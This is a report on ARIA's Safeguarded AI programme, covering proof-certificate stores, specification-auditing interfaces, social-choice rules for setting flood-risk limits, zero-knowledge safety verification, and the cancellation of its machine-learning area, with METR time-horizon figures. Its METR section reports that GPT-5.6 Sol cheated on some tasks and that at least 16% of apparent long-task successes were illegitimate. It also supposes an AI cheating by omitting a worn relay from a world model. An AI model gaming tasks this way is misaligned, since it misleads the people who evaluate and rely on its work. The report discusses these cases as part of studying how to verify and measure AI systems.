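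3. The checker repeats the eight sums for each of the twelve certificates. That makes 96 sums, against 8,000 for all the tanks. The old certificate, levels 1 to 4, still works, so no agent has to search for a new one.
4. The store records the change, its author and the earlier version.
5. The change reaches the other copies. In one of them, an agent has just changed the rule for one of the twelve tanks so that its pump starts at level 2. The merged design fails, and the agent gets the counterexample: level 2, pump on, no draw. That tank keeps its last verified design until the agent finds a combination that passes, for instance by going back to the old rule.

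The saving depends on where the engineers draw the lines between parts. If the new pump had let them guarantee only that the level stays between 1 and 5, in a taller tank, the contract would have changed, and the store would have had to recheck every proof that uses it. Checking a certificate is also easier than finding one. When an old certificate fails, someone has to find a new one, which for a neural controller means more training. Ammann therefore wants the store to keep counterexamples with the models they concern, so that the next search can use them.

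The steps describe the design. None of the software that the programme's teams have made public does all of this.

### Where people still have to look

People at the water company don't need to read the 96 sums, but they do need to read the contract, because no machine can check whether it matches what they meant.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the tank's contract typed "as long as the village draws less than one unit a minute" instead of "at most one", using < in place of ≤. Since draws come in whole units, the contract now applies only when the village draws nothing. A controller that never starts the pump meets it, just as it met a specification that required only that the tank not overflow.

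ARIA wants the interface to help people find such mistakes and say what they want. Its call and Ammann's thesis describe several tasks.

**Authoring** means writing models and specifications with AI assistants, and moving between plain words, formulas and diagrams. One early component ARIA had in mind would let people edit string diagrams by dragging boxes and wires.

**Elicitation** means helping people to state goals and facts they have never written down. HASH's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, said in ARIA's *HASH* (2026) that a supply chain that looks like ten steps may have fifty, with twenty branches and several emergency policies. Company records often leave out the decisions that shape how the system works. HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, had found that colleagues could talk for some time before noticing that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

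**Auditing** means looking for hidden assumptions and odd cases. For the mistaken contract, a tool could show sample runs of the tank, in which a reviewer might notice that the village never draws water. The tool could also replace the controller with one that does nothing and check whether the contract still holds. If it does, the contract is too weak.

Oversight means keeping track of work that is produced much faster than people can read it. After the pump is changed, a good interface would show the engineer the failed merge and the new figure of 3 units a minute. That figure comes from the manufacturer, and all twelve certificates depend on it.

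**Run-time monitoring** means comparing the real system with its model, as with the worn relay. Here a monitor would raise an alarm if the manufacturer had sent the old pump by mistake, because the level would sometimes rise by less than the minimum the model allows.

There is little evidence yet about how well people catch wrong specifications, with or without such tools. HASH's account, based on experience with clients and colleagues, suggests that the worst errors are omissions, which are harder to see than a wrong symbol. Ammann's reading list includes Lahiri's *Intent formalization: A grand challenge for reliable coding in the age of AI agents* (2026).

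ARIA said it would judge the interface by reviews from other Creators, on whether the features are relevant, useful and fast. Reviews can show that people like a tool, but not whether it helps them find mistakes, because reviewers cannot report mistakes they have overlooked. A better test would be to plant known errors in a set of specifications and count how many people find with and without the tool. ARIA did not ask for such a test in its call.

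### What exists and what is still a design

| Software | Who makes it | State |
|---|---|---|
| CatColab | Topos Institute | Public; version 0.6 announced in June 2026 |
| Automerge | Ink & Switch | Public |
| GAIOS, with Keyhive and Subduction | Ink & Switch | In internal testing in late 2025, with a public release to follow |
| Geolog | Several researchers in the programme | Prototype |
| alifib | Researchers in the programme | Experimental |
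| hgres and SemType | HASH | Released |
| HashQL | HASH | Preview |
| UHURA | HASH | In development |
| One store that checks proofs for many agents at once | | Design |

**CatColab** is the easiest of these for an outsider to try, since it runs on a public website. Patterson (2024) announced it as a way to make modelling languages from category theory accessible to more people. Users choose a notation suited to their field, such as Petri nets or stock-and-flow diagrams, and build a model together in a shared notebook. Each diagram represents an exact mathematical object, so colleagues can debate the model's content without first having to agree on how to interpret it.

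Version 0.2 of CatColab came out in February 2025. Two more releases followed by January 2026, and Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) introduced notebooks that people can combine and new ways of analysing Petri nets. Version 0.5 followed in March and let users join Petri nets by sharing places. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users can now also join stock-and-flow diagrams by sharing stocks, so this kind of composition is available for every notation in the tool. For example, if one epidemiologist's model of infection and another's model of vaccination both contain a stock of susceptible people, they can share that stock to get a single model in which infection and vaccination draw on the same people. Topos Institute had announced no later version by 9 November 2026.

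CatColab implements the part of the theory about joining models along their shared parts. It helps people write models, but it is not the store for certificates that ARIA wants.

**Automerge**, Ink & Switch's engine for keeping several copies of a document in sync, provides version control for GAIOS. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* describes a platform to which the programme's other teams can connect their modelling and simulation tools. The lab has added Keyhive, a permissions system in which a digital key lets its holder do certain things with a document, such as open it. The lab was still working on encryption between users and on the problem of backdated edits. Because there is no central clock, an agent that has lost access could submit an edit with an earlier date, which matters because the system is meant to let people work with agents they do not trust.

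The lab's servers also sometimes timed out when documents were large or very busy, so it wrote Subduction. This software cuts a document into pieces and sends only the pieces that the other copy lacks. The lab promised to publish GAIOS's source code over the following year.

Geolog comes closest to a store that accepts only valid proofs. It keeps earlier versions, checks axioms and can derive new facts from old ones. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) describes a shared effort with ambitious goals and "some controversial theses". According to the prototype's documentation, the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the entire project, including the documentation. This was a quick way to try out an idea, but the store would be part of the trusted computing base, so somebody would have to check the code very carefully or replace it. Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Summary* (2026) is sceptical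 that the prototype is ready. The prototype is a command-line program that cannot spread its work over several machines, and it is not comparable to established proof assistants such as Lean. It demonstrates one of the five requirements reasonably well and leaves parallel checking and local copies for later.

**alifib** is a programming language and proof assistant whose programs are diagrams. Its developers call the language experimental. In the programme's public notebook, hosted by Ink & Switch, they write that the computer checks and runs the diagrams themselves, not text that the diagrams illustrate. This fits Ammann's wish for structured objects.

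HASH has released several tools that it had been building for years. hgres is a database engine for graphs in which every entry has a type, a history and a record of where it came from. SemType is a shared vocabulary that helps people and agents exchange data without ambiguity, and HashQL is a query language. Vilkinsons wrote in May 2026 that these products closely match Ammann's requirements. They cover types, history and origins, but Vilkinsons describes none that rejects entries that lack a proof.

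The twelve-month reviews were due around June 2026. HASH presumably passed, since it was still planning its next year of work on UHURA late that month. ARIA had said in the spring that the contracts, money and objectives for the tools were unchanged, and that it would turn the tools into open infrastructure for others to use. The back-end contracts end around September 2027, which leaves less than a year to combine the separate programs into one system. The cybersecurity projects do not have to wait for that system, because Ammann funds them to apply methods that already work.

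## Who decides what counts as safe

A proof can establish that the chance of a flood is below one in a thousand, but the people who live below the dam, and those who would pay to reduce the risk further, should decide whether that is low enough. ARIA's social integration work, TA1.4, addresses that question, as well as how an organisation can trust a proof that somebody else produced and which institutions should keep the tools accountable.

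ARIA opened its call for this work in October 2024. It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, and looked for people from economics, law and the social and political sciences. It planned to spend another £1 million on a second phase to evaluate the technology's effects on society. ARIA chose six teams.

| Lead | Organisation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Brill | University of Warwick | How to combine people's conflicting views on acceptable risk |
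| Aviv Ovadya | AI & Democracy Foundation | How public deliberation can produce specifications for AI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Institute for Law & AI | How to make AI systems follow the law |
| Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe | Meaning Alignment Institute | How to build a research field around better formal models of society |
| Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, with Yang Zhang | University of Birmingham; CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security | How to verify that an AI system is safe without revealing its secrets |
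| Alex Petropoulos | Centre for Future Generations | How AI could help to govern organisations that develop advanced AI |

### One reservoir, two limits

Suppose an AI controller runs a reservoir above a valley. Keeping the reservoir fuller reduces the water company's pumping costs but makes a storm more likely to cause a flood. Somebody has to set a limit, x, in the specification on how much the controller may add to the yearly chance of a flood, measured in ten-thousandths.

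Every household in the valley would lose £60,000 in a flood, so each unit of x costs it £6 a year on average. Water bills fall as x rises, but quadrupling x only doubles the saving. Farms use more water, so they save more. In pounds a year,

farm household's gain = 24√x − 6x

other household's gain = 12√x − 6x.

A farm household does at least as well as before for any x up to 16, and the others for any x up to 4. Those are the two groups' limits. Here are three ways to turn them into one number:

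| Rule | x | Farm household's gain | Other household's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two limits | 10 | £15.89 | −£22.05 |
| Veto: the highest x that neither group rejects | 4 | £24.00 | £0 |
| Nash bargaining solution | about 1.5 | £20.39 | £5.70 |

The average is worse than the veto for both groups. A limit is the point where the benefits run out, so it is a poor guide to what a household would like. An average also rewards people for misstating their limits. If the other households claimed to accept no extra risk, x would fall to 8 and their loss to £14.06. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points to medians for setting thresholds of this kind. If five people name limits of 1, 4, 4, 4 and 16, the average is 5.8 and the median is 4. If the last person says 100 instead, the average rises to 22.6 and the median stays at 4.

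The veto protects the ordinary households from a loss, but they get none of the gain. The farms get the outcome they would have picked themselves, x = 4, where their gain is highest. If any single household could use the veto, a household that refuses any extra risk would stop the project.

The Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the x that gives the largest product when the two groups' gains over having no agreement are multiplied together. The product is 108 at x = 1, 116 at 1.5 and 109 at 2. Nobody has to decide whether a pound matters more to a farmer than to a neighbour, because doubling all of one group's figures doubles every product and doesn't change the best x. But the solution favours people with good alternatives. If the farms could gain £10 a year from their own well without an agreement, the best x would rise to about 1.75, and an ordinary household's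 gain would fall to £5.37.

A single probability may also not be enough to define what is safe. A 1-in-100 annual chance of an accident that kills one person and a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of one that kills a hundred both mean 0.01 deaths a year on average, but many people would not treat them alike. Nuclear and aviation regulators use societal risk curves, which set how often accidents of each size are allowed to happen. ARIA asked for ways to work with the public to draw up such curves for high-stakes AI.

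### Asking people for a yes or a no

Few people could write down a formula for their gain from a reservoir. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, ask them only whether a proposal is acceptable. Goldberg belongs to Brill's team, and ARIA helped to fund the paper. Its main idea is that a mixture of options can satisfy everybody when no single option does. In their example three stakeholders score three options, and each has a minimum score:

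| Stakeholder | Option A | Option B | Option C | Minimum | 25% A, 60% B, 15% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

Each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but all three accept the mixture. The algorithm never sees the scores. It takes one option that a stakeholder accepts and one they reject, then proposes mixtures of the two until it finds where their answer changes. With three options, two such points determine the stakeholder's limit. To ask fewer questions, the algorithm works out a stakeholder's limit only when they reject the current proposal. It ends with a mixture that everyone accepts or a proof that none exists, in which case the engineers need to design better options.

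The method assumes that people judge a mixture by its average. A household that thinks option C is reckless may still object if the controller uses it only 15% of the time. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) considers cases where no mixture satisfies everyone, and looks for one that misses people's limits by as little as possible overall. Yes-or-no answers can show exactly where some people's limits lie, but not how fast things get worse for them beyond those limits. In such cases, no algorithm can guarantee the best compromise, however many questions it asks.

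*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), an ARIA-funded paper that Brill also co-wrote, replaces the individual veto with one that grows with the size of the group. A group can block an option if none of its members approves of it and they all prefer a large enough share of all the options to it. For a group with 30% of the voters, that share must be more than 70%. If 100 residents are choosing among ten possible settings for the reservoir, thirty who agree with one another can block their two worst settings, because they prefer nine settings to the worst and eight to the second worst. They cannot block the third worst, because they prefer only seven of the ten to it, which is not more than 70%. Anyone who asks why a setting is off the list can learn which group blocked it.

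Whoever draws up the list of options has power over the result. If the water company adds ten absurd settings that everybody ranks last, there are now twenty, and the thirty residents can no longer block the worst of the original ten, because they prefer only nine of the twenty to it. Dong and colleagues tested their rules on data from elections, ethical judgements about AI and moral dilemmas, but a harder test would be protecting a minority from an operator who also chooses the options.

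### The political choice behind the number

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that, without risk limits that society has accepted, AI promoters can use the language of safety to give products a "veneer of safety". A certificate for 1.5 in 10,000 is open to this charge because the figure looks like an engineering result. It came from a choice among bargaining rules, and the farms would have preferred a different rule.

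The teams' work supports a partial answer. Once the number and the rule are written down, people can work out who gains and who loses, as in the reservoir table, and object. They have less to object to under current practice. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the leading AI companies rely on thresholds for what a model can do, often without a safety margin, and methods for judging a system's total risk remain underdeveloped.

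But writing the rule down doesn't make it neutral. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that each way of combining views, such as equal weighting, consensus or user choice, builds in different priorities, and that in high-stakes settings the rule itself may need public justification. Bachmann and colleagues would have a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, decide questions like how much weight each group gets. Somebody then has to choose the council, and no formula can settle who that should be, so in practice the decision probably falls to an ordinary institution such as a parliament or a regulator. Bachmann and colleagues accept this limit and do not want voting theory to replace democratic government.

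A more technical objection comes from Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* describes the argument that AI therefore cannot follow the goals of society as a whole, and a reply by Korinek and Balwit, who think partial success is still possible. The theorem is less of an obstacle here because it does not apply to the Nash solution, which uses the size of people's gains as well as their order. However, the Nash solution needs more information, which people can misreport.

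O'Keefe's project suggests taking the standard from the law. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which is critical of the idea, O'Keefe and colleagues consider law more objective and more democratically grounded than "human values", which are hard to define in a divided society. The critic replies that legal systems conflict, and that following the spirit of a law means working out its purpose, which raises the argument about values again. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) treats law as a complement to other methods. For the reservoir, an engineer could turn a statute forbidding the company to discriminate between households into a specification, but somebody would still have to choose x under a duty to take "reasonable care".

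Edelman and Lowe's institute goes further than adjusting the number. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI and institutions together, using "thick models of value". Edelman and Lowe wrote it with a large group of co-authors, including Jobst Heitzig from Brill's team.

### A proof for someone who did not write it

Suppose the valley agrees on x = 1.5 and the water company sends the regulator a certificate. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann asks how an imagined outsider who had no part in the verification could know that the proof concerns this system rather than another. For example, the company may have proved one controller safe and installed a newer one.

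If the company has no secrets, much of the problem is routine. It hands over the controller, world model, specification and certificate, and the regulator runs the checker and records a fingerprint of the controller's file. Later the regulator compares this fingerprint with that of the software in the control box. A box that has been tampered with could report the right fingerprint while running something else, so the report has to come from a part the company cannot alter. One such part is a secure chip that fingerprints the software as it loads and signs the result with a key built in by the chip's manufacturer. The regulator then trusts the manufacturer instead of the water company. Ammann (2025) argued for privacy-preserving checks in AI hardware in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, written in a personal capacity.

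Companies often have secrets, and the Birmingham team works on that case. Berrang describes the aim as verifying safety guarantees without revealing sensitive details of the model or its data. The main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) applies it to formal verification, keeping the system secret while the specification and the certificate are public.

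The last water tank illustrates the idea. It overflows at level 5, and its certificate is levels 1 to 4. The company wants to hide its pumping rule.

1. It lists the next level for each of the four levels and both possible draws, and puts each of the eight numbers into a commitment. This is the digital version of a sealed envelope: nobody can read the number, and the company cannot change it later.
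2. It proves to the regulator that every sealed number lies between 1 and 4. In effect, it answers random questions about the envelopes that it could answer correctly, barring absurd luck, only if the claim were true.
3. It proves in the same way that the starting level is between 1 and 4. The regulator can conclude that the sealed system never overflows or runs dry, and has not learned when the pump runs.

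Real controllers are far bigger, and zero-knowledge proofs multiply the computation needed for every calculation. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), written outside the programme at Yale and the University of Illinois, reduces that computation by letting the model's owner search for bounds with ordinary software and using the zero-knowledge proof only to show that the bounds are right. For a neural network with 2.9 million parameters, the system takes 5 minutes to make a proof and 10 seconds to check it. Earlier private systems of this kind handled networks about ten thousand times smaller. However, the proof shows only that every input close enough to one given input gets the same label, and a reservoir controller would need a guarantee for every state it might meet.

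Secrecy also creates a problem that faster methods will not solve. The eight sealed numbers describe the company's model of the tank, and if that model leaves out a worn relay, the regulator cannot tell. It is probably safest to publish the world model and the specification, where mistakes are hardest to catch, and seal only the controller. The regulator would still need secure hardware, or a further proof for each decision, to know that the sealed controller is the one in use.

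The software that checks a zero-knowledge proof is also part of the trusted computing base. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in Google's code for such proofs to forge a proof of a better result about quantum circuits than Google had achieved. Interest in the area is still growing. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, two AI safety organisations, brought together over 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026 for the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), on how outsiders can get reliable evidence about AI systems without full access to them.

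### Keeping the tools accountable

A certificate can remain valid after the agreement behind it no longer holds. If rising house prices double the loss from a flood to £120,000, the ordinary households' limit drops from 4 to 1, and the controller with x = 1.5 now costs each of them £3.30 a year, even though the proof has not changed. Somebody must have the power to reopen the decision, and the households need a way to ask for that. Ammann calls this problem stewardship. She worries that institutions may adopt the new tools and lose the channels through which people now keep those institutions in line with their interests.

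In 2024 ARIA focused mostly on the organisations that would build the most capable systems. It wanted decision procedures that an organisation could write into its bylaws, covering releases, publications and experiments that might leak powerful malware. The first user was to be the winner of the £18 million grant for the machine-learning area, and the social integration teams could have tested its proposed governance in simulated crises. When ARIA cancelled that area, the work lost its most obvious user. ARIA could have made good governance a condition of the grant, but it has no such leverage over private AI companies. Petropoulos's project, on governing organisations of this kind, was probably the most vulnerable to the cancellation.

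ARIA also asked how to share the gains if safeguarded AI automates a lot of work, and suggested options such as insurance against job losses in particular occupations. It said it would judge every project by its influence on the design and use of these systems, during the programme and afterwards. Most of the results so far are theorems and algorithms, which other people would have to adopt.

The University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification* page lists 30 September 2026 as the end date of the 18-month project. ARIA had expected to open the second phase, which covers effects on society, around late 2026. In late September, the only funding ARIA advertised for the programme was for cybersecurity.

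## The machine-learning area and its cancellation

The organisation whose bylaws the social integration teams hoped to influence was never created. ARIA had set aside £18 million for it, about 30% of the programme's budget. It was meant to supply the AI for the gatekeeper, in the form of frontier models adapted to help people write world models and specifications, find proofs, and train controllers that are easy to verify.

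In its April 2025 call, ARIA expected the organisation to copy an existing frontier model and fine-tune the copy (continue its training on narrower material) rather than train a large model from scratch. The organisation would fine-tune in several ways in parallel and combine the results into one workflow.

### Four objectives

ARIA called the first objective "world-modelling ML" (machine learning). The engineers of the regional grid might have wiring plans, fault logs and a lot of unwritten knowledge, which an AI assistant would help them turn into a formal model that people could audit. The model had to agree with current science and predict the effects of any relevant intervention, such as closing a line for repairs. The engineers and the assistant would then use it to write specifications for safety and performance.

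The second objective, coherent reasoning, was to draw correct conclusions from such a model quickly. If the grid has 60 lines, each either working or broken, there are 2⁶⁰ possible combinations, about a billion billion. Calculating the chance of a blackout by checking each one would take too long. ARIA suggested amortised inference, in which a neural network trains once on many examples and then estimates probabilities directly. Another option was to have a network guide an exact search towards the most promising cases.

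Quick estimates can contradict one another. Suppose the network puts the chance of a blackout at 2% on stormy days and 0.1% on calm days, and one day in ten is stormy. The chance on a random day must then be 0.29%. If the network gives 0.1% when asked for that figure directly, an operator with a limit of 0.2% can pass by using that answer instead of calculating the figure from the other two. ARIA wanted training methods with explicit constraints against such contradictions.

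The third objective, safety verification, covered the search for proof certificates. ARIA also accepted the weaker verifiers that Dalrymple had allowed in August 2024. In these, a network estimates the probability that a plan will cause harm, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan if the estimate is above the limit.

The fourth objective was to train the controller itself to perform well with a safety guarantee over a fixed period, such as the next hour. It also covered the backup controller that takes over when a check fails. ARIA was mainly interested in harm the AI would cause, rather than harm it might fail to prevent.

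ARIA told applicants not to tackle the four objectives separately or in sequence. For example, a world model that contradicts itself is useless for proofs, so the modelling work might need the reasoning methods to produce a reliable model.

Applicants also had to propose a measure of progress for each objective and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already scored on it. They then had to forecast the score over two years, assuming that general progress in AI would not slow down. ARIA was in effect asking how much a dedicated team would add to what the AI industry would deliver anyway.

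### One organisation with strict rules

ARIA (2024) first asked for expressions of interest in August 2024, when it already wanted a single non-profit organisation. It ran the competition in two phases because £18 million was a large award to make based on one application.

Phase 1 opened on 2 April 2025 with £1 million for up to five teams. Each team would have one or two people working full time for three and a half months, solely to write a full proposal for Phase 2. Teams could meet Dalrymple and Bengio at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. ARIA could share a team's general ideas about governance with the other teams, because it wanted the best governance structure whichever team won.

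ARIA funded "a handful" of teams. One Phase 1 project came from Conjecture, a London AI company that calls its approach cognitive emulation. According to Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, the company trains language models for specific, predictable tasks and builds AI systems from components, using these models sparingly. Conjecture contrasts this with a "risky default path" of training one extremely capable general model and adding agents to it. For-profit companies could not receive the £18 million, so a company like Conjecture would have had to set up a separate non-profit to receive it.

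Phase 2 opened on 25 June 2025, and anyone could apply, whether or not they had received Phase 1 funding. ARIA asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages, with up to 10 pages on the technical plan and up to 40 on the organisation. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning. The winner would have worked from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027.

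ARIA had two main reasons for choosing a single organisation. The four objectives depended on one another, so dividing them among several teams would have made the work harder. The results could also be dangerous, and one organisation is easier to guard than several. For example, a system that can find a controller to keep a grid stable through every fault in its world model could probably also find the sequence of faults most likely to black the grid out.

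The rules followed from the same worry:

- **Ownership.** The body had to be a non-profit, and applicants had to explain how they would keep it one. They also had to show that nobody could later move its inventions out through a spin-off, a restructuring or an exclusive licence.
- **Board.** The board's sole mission was to see that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity as a whole. That covered publications and access to the models as well as commercial products.
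- **Security.** Technical work had to take place in a secure environment, with serious protection against leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of ideas for algorithms.
- **Location.** The organisation had to be in the UK and keep most of its research and spending there. It could form partnerships abroad if they suited its mission.

ARIA excluded universities and companies as direct hosts because it did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. Either could instead create an affiliated body with its own board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, as an example of a body that a university might help set up.

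The rules on partnerships also had a diplomatic purpose. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) listed joint working groups, shared funding and information-sharing as possible forms of international cooperation. A non-profit with a public mission would have been a more natural partner for foreign governments than a company with shareholders.

Other parts of the programme also depended on the winner, which was to approve the requirements for the back end and the interface by May 2026 and take over maintenance of the finished code in August or September 2027.

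### The decision to stop

ARIA explained the cancellation on 28 November 2025, but Dalrymple had probably decided on it in September. He recalled making the decision very close to the closing date for applications, which was 1 October unless ARIA had moved it.

He doubted that anyone would win, because he now expected many of the skills the team was to develop to "come online soon by default". A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable than when he had designed the programme. He had not considered that ARIA could abandon the selection so late until its chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, suggested it in a conversation with him and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist.

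ARIA had warned in April that it would have a high bar for the award and might fund no team. Stopping early spared ARIA the review and shortlisted applicants their interviews, but most of these applicants must have nearly finished proposals of up to 50 pages and spent months asking other funders for conditional promises.

It also meant that ARIA never read the forecasts it had requested of how much each team expected to add to general progress. Dalrymple had some knowledge of the Phase 1 teams' plans, because they had been able to discuss them with him, but the evidence he gave in public was about AI models in general rather than the teams.

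### METR's measurements

Dalrymple cited measurements by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, as evidence that frontier models had outpaced his expectations. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's **time horizon** is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR also calculates time horizons for a success rate of 80%.

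The table gives METR's figures for some of the leading models. The figures for 2025 up to GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The later figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took most of them from METR's data file in October 2026. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, so the comparison between the two groups is rough.

| Model | Date | Half of attempts succeed | 80% succeed |
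|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 50 min | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 h | 49 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 h | 66 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 h | 70 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 3.1 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 h to over 270 h | |

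If Dalrymple made his decision in September 2025, GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had published by then, and was close to the trend. METR had estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and at that rate o3's 1 hour 32 minutes in April would have grown to about 2 hours 12 minutes by early August. But Dalrymple formed his expectations when the programme was being designed in early 2024, before METR had published any trend. Progress could therefore have been faster than he planned for and still have matched METR's forecast.

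In August 2025 tdko drew a different conclusion from the same figures, calling GPT-5's result strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. On tdko's reading, the scenario implied an 80% time horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025. The best model in the table that year reached 66 minutes, so tdko was right about that forecast. Dalrymple's conclusion depended on a much weaker claim, that general models would soon do the work as well as a team that would not start until 2026.

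For software, he has turned out to be right. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given a time horizon of about five hours by April 2026, but the early Mythos Preview reached about 17. According to Metavert, METR now puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

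The newest figures are the least reliable, since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. The uncertainty range for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which Ammann cites as evidence of faster progress, METR had measured human working times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

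GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its time horizon depends on how METR counts those attempts. It is about 11 hours if METR counts them as failures, 71 if it excludes them and over 270 if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these estimates a robust measurement.

Even a perfect measurement would cover only part of what ARIA wanted. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can mark. Writing a world model of a power grid is not self-contained, and a computer can't mark the result. METR expects time horizons for other valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

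### Which skills arrived by default

General models have come closest to ARIA's third objective, verification. Claude produced the proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic published in October 2026, and no specialised non-profit had to fine-tune a model for them. Dei Vilkinsons of HASH, who was part of the programme, wrote in May 2026 that fine-tuning models for verification had originally seemed necessary for using the programme's mathematical tools, but no longer did.

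Proof search suits general models because a proof kernel can check every attempt, so a model can keep trying until one passes. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps with the tasks that had mixed results, though not with those the model always fails, so a short 80% time horizon (the length of task a model completes 80% of the time) matters much less.

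Verification of systems with noise and neural controllers is less advanced. Žikelić, Neustroev and their colleagues found certificates for systems with two variables, using small networks trained for the purpose rather than frontier models. A frontier model can write and run the training code, and METR's tasks include machine learning, so general models may have most of the skills needed to train controllers, the fourth objective. But nobody in the programme has yet published a certified controller for anything like a regional grid, and ARIA has cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical projects, in which a team might have tried.

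General models have met the first objective only in part. They can draft a formal model from documents, since this is much like writing a program, but the draft may not describe the real system. According to ARIA, the HASH team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 industry professionals while building its models. An agent can put such interviews into formal notation, but somebody still has to notice if the fifty-step process has a branch that no one mentioned. Vilkinsons wrote that the 2026 thesis had stepped back from machine learning for world models, but that the question still matters and HASH is continuing to invest in it.

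The second objective, coherent reasoning, is probably the furthest from complete. A language model's probability estimates are not guaranteed to agree with one another. For the water tank, an agent can avoid this problem by writing a program that does the calculation exactly, but for the grid with 60 lines, the program would have to go through the same billion billion combinations. The agent would instead need a good approximation and a limit on its error, and ARIA wanted the team to research how to find them.

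So the skills that came by default are mainly the ones whose results a computer can check, probably because AI companies can train models on many such tasks automatically. Dalrymple's reasoning was sound for proofs but much weaker for world models and the estimates people draw from them.

### The argument for a dedicated team

Given that pattern, ARIA could have kept a smaller competition for modelling and coherent reasoning and left proof search to the AI companies. Cheating by AI models strengthens the case for this option. According to Metavert, METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. A proof kernel would not catch an AI that cheated by leaving the worn relay out of its world model. A team that only trained models to state their uncertainty honestly would have worked on the part of the problem where automatic checks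 help least.

There are also good arguments for the cancellation. The team would have had about £9 million a year from ARIA and would have needed a frontier model to fine-tune. The companies that own the strongest models rarely let outsiders copy the weights, so the team would have had to find a company willing to share or start from a weaker, openly available model. Any advantage from fine-tuning might have disappeared with the next model release. The team would also have depended on the theory teams' unfinished modelling language.

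The security rules also lost much of their purpose once ARIA no longer expected access to dangerous AI to stay limited. Forty pages on governance would have ensured careful control of only one organisation, while several companies were developing similar capabilities.

Dalrymple also hoped to influence those companies by giving them material to train on. In the November interview he described them as eager for new and difficult tasks to train their next models on. The programme would publish its tools and examples openly, the companies would train on them, and the resulting models would make the tools more useful. This is much cheaper than running a separate laboratory. It should work well for verified software, which the companies' customers want, but the companies have less reason to train models on how a British supply chain behaves or on the uncertainty in a flood forecast.

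According to Ammann, the tools that received the £18 million include the interface for writing and auditing world models, which covers part of the first objective by helping people do the work. The programme still lacks the organisation that was meant to approve the requirements for those tools and maintain their code after 2027.

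## Trials in energy, medicine, transport and supply chains

From early 2025, ARIA funded nine other teams to run cyber-physical projects. The organisation that ARIA never created would also have worked on test problems from these teams. ARIA wanted the teams to show that guaranteed safe AI would bring economic benefits that ordinary AI does not. To show this, somebody who runs a grid, a factory or a clinical trial would have to prefer the AI with the guarantee.

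### What ARIA asked for

In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for Phase 1, with projects lasting up to 15 months. It looked for developers who would build products for one industry, and for operators in that industry who would supply data and criticism. It preferred jobs where people don't yet trust AI because a mistake would be serious. The developers had to deliver:

- a "curriculum" of test problems in one application, from simple to complex;
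- an account of customers' needs, including their safety requirements;
- data or a simulator, with tests for comparing a new controller with current operations;
- a believable route to deployment.

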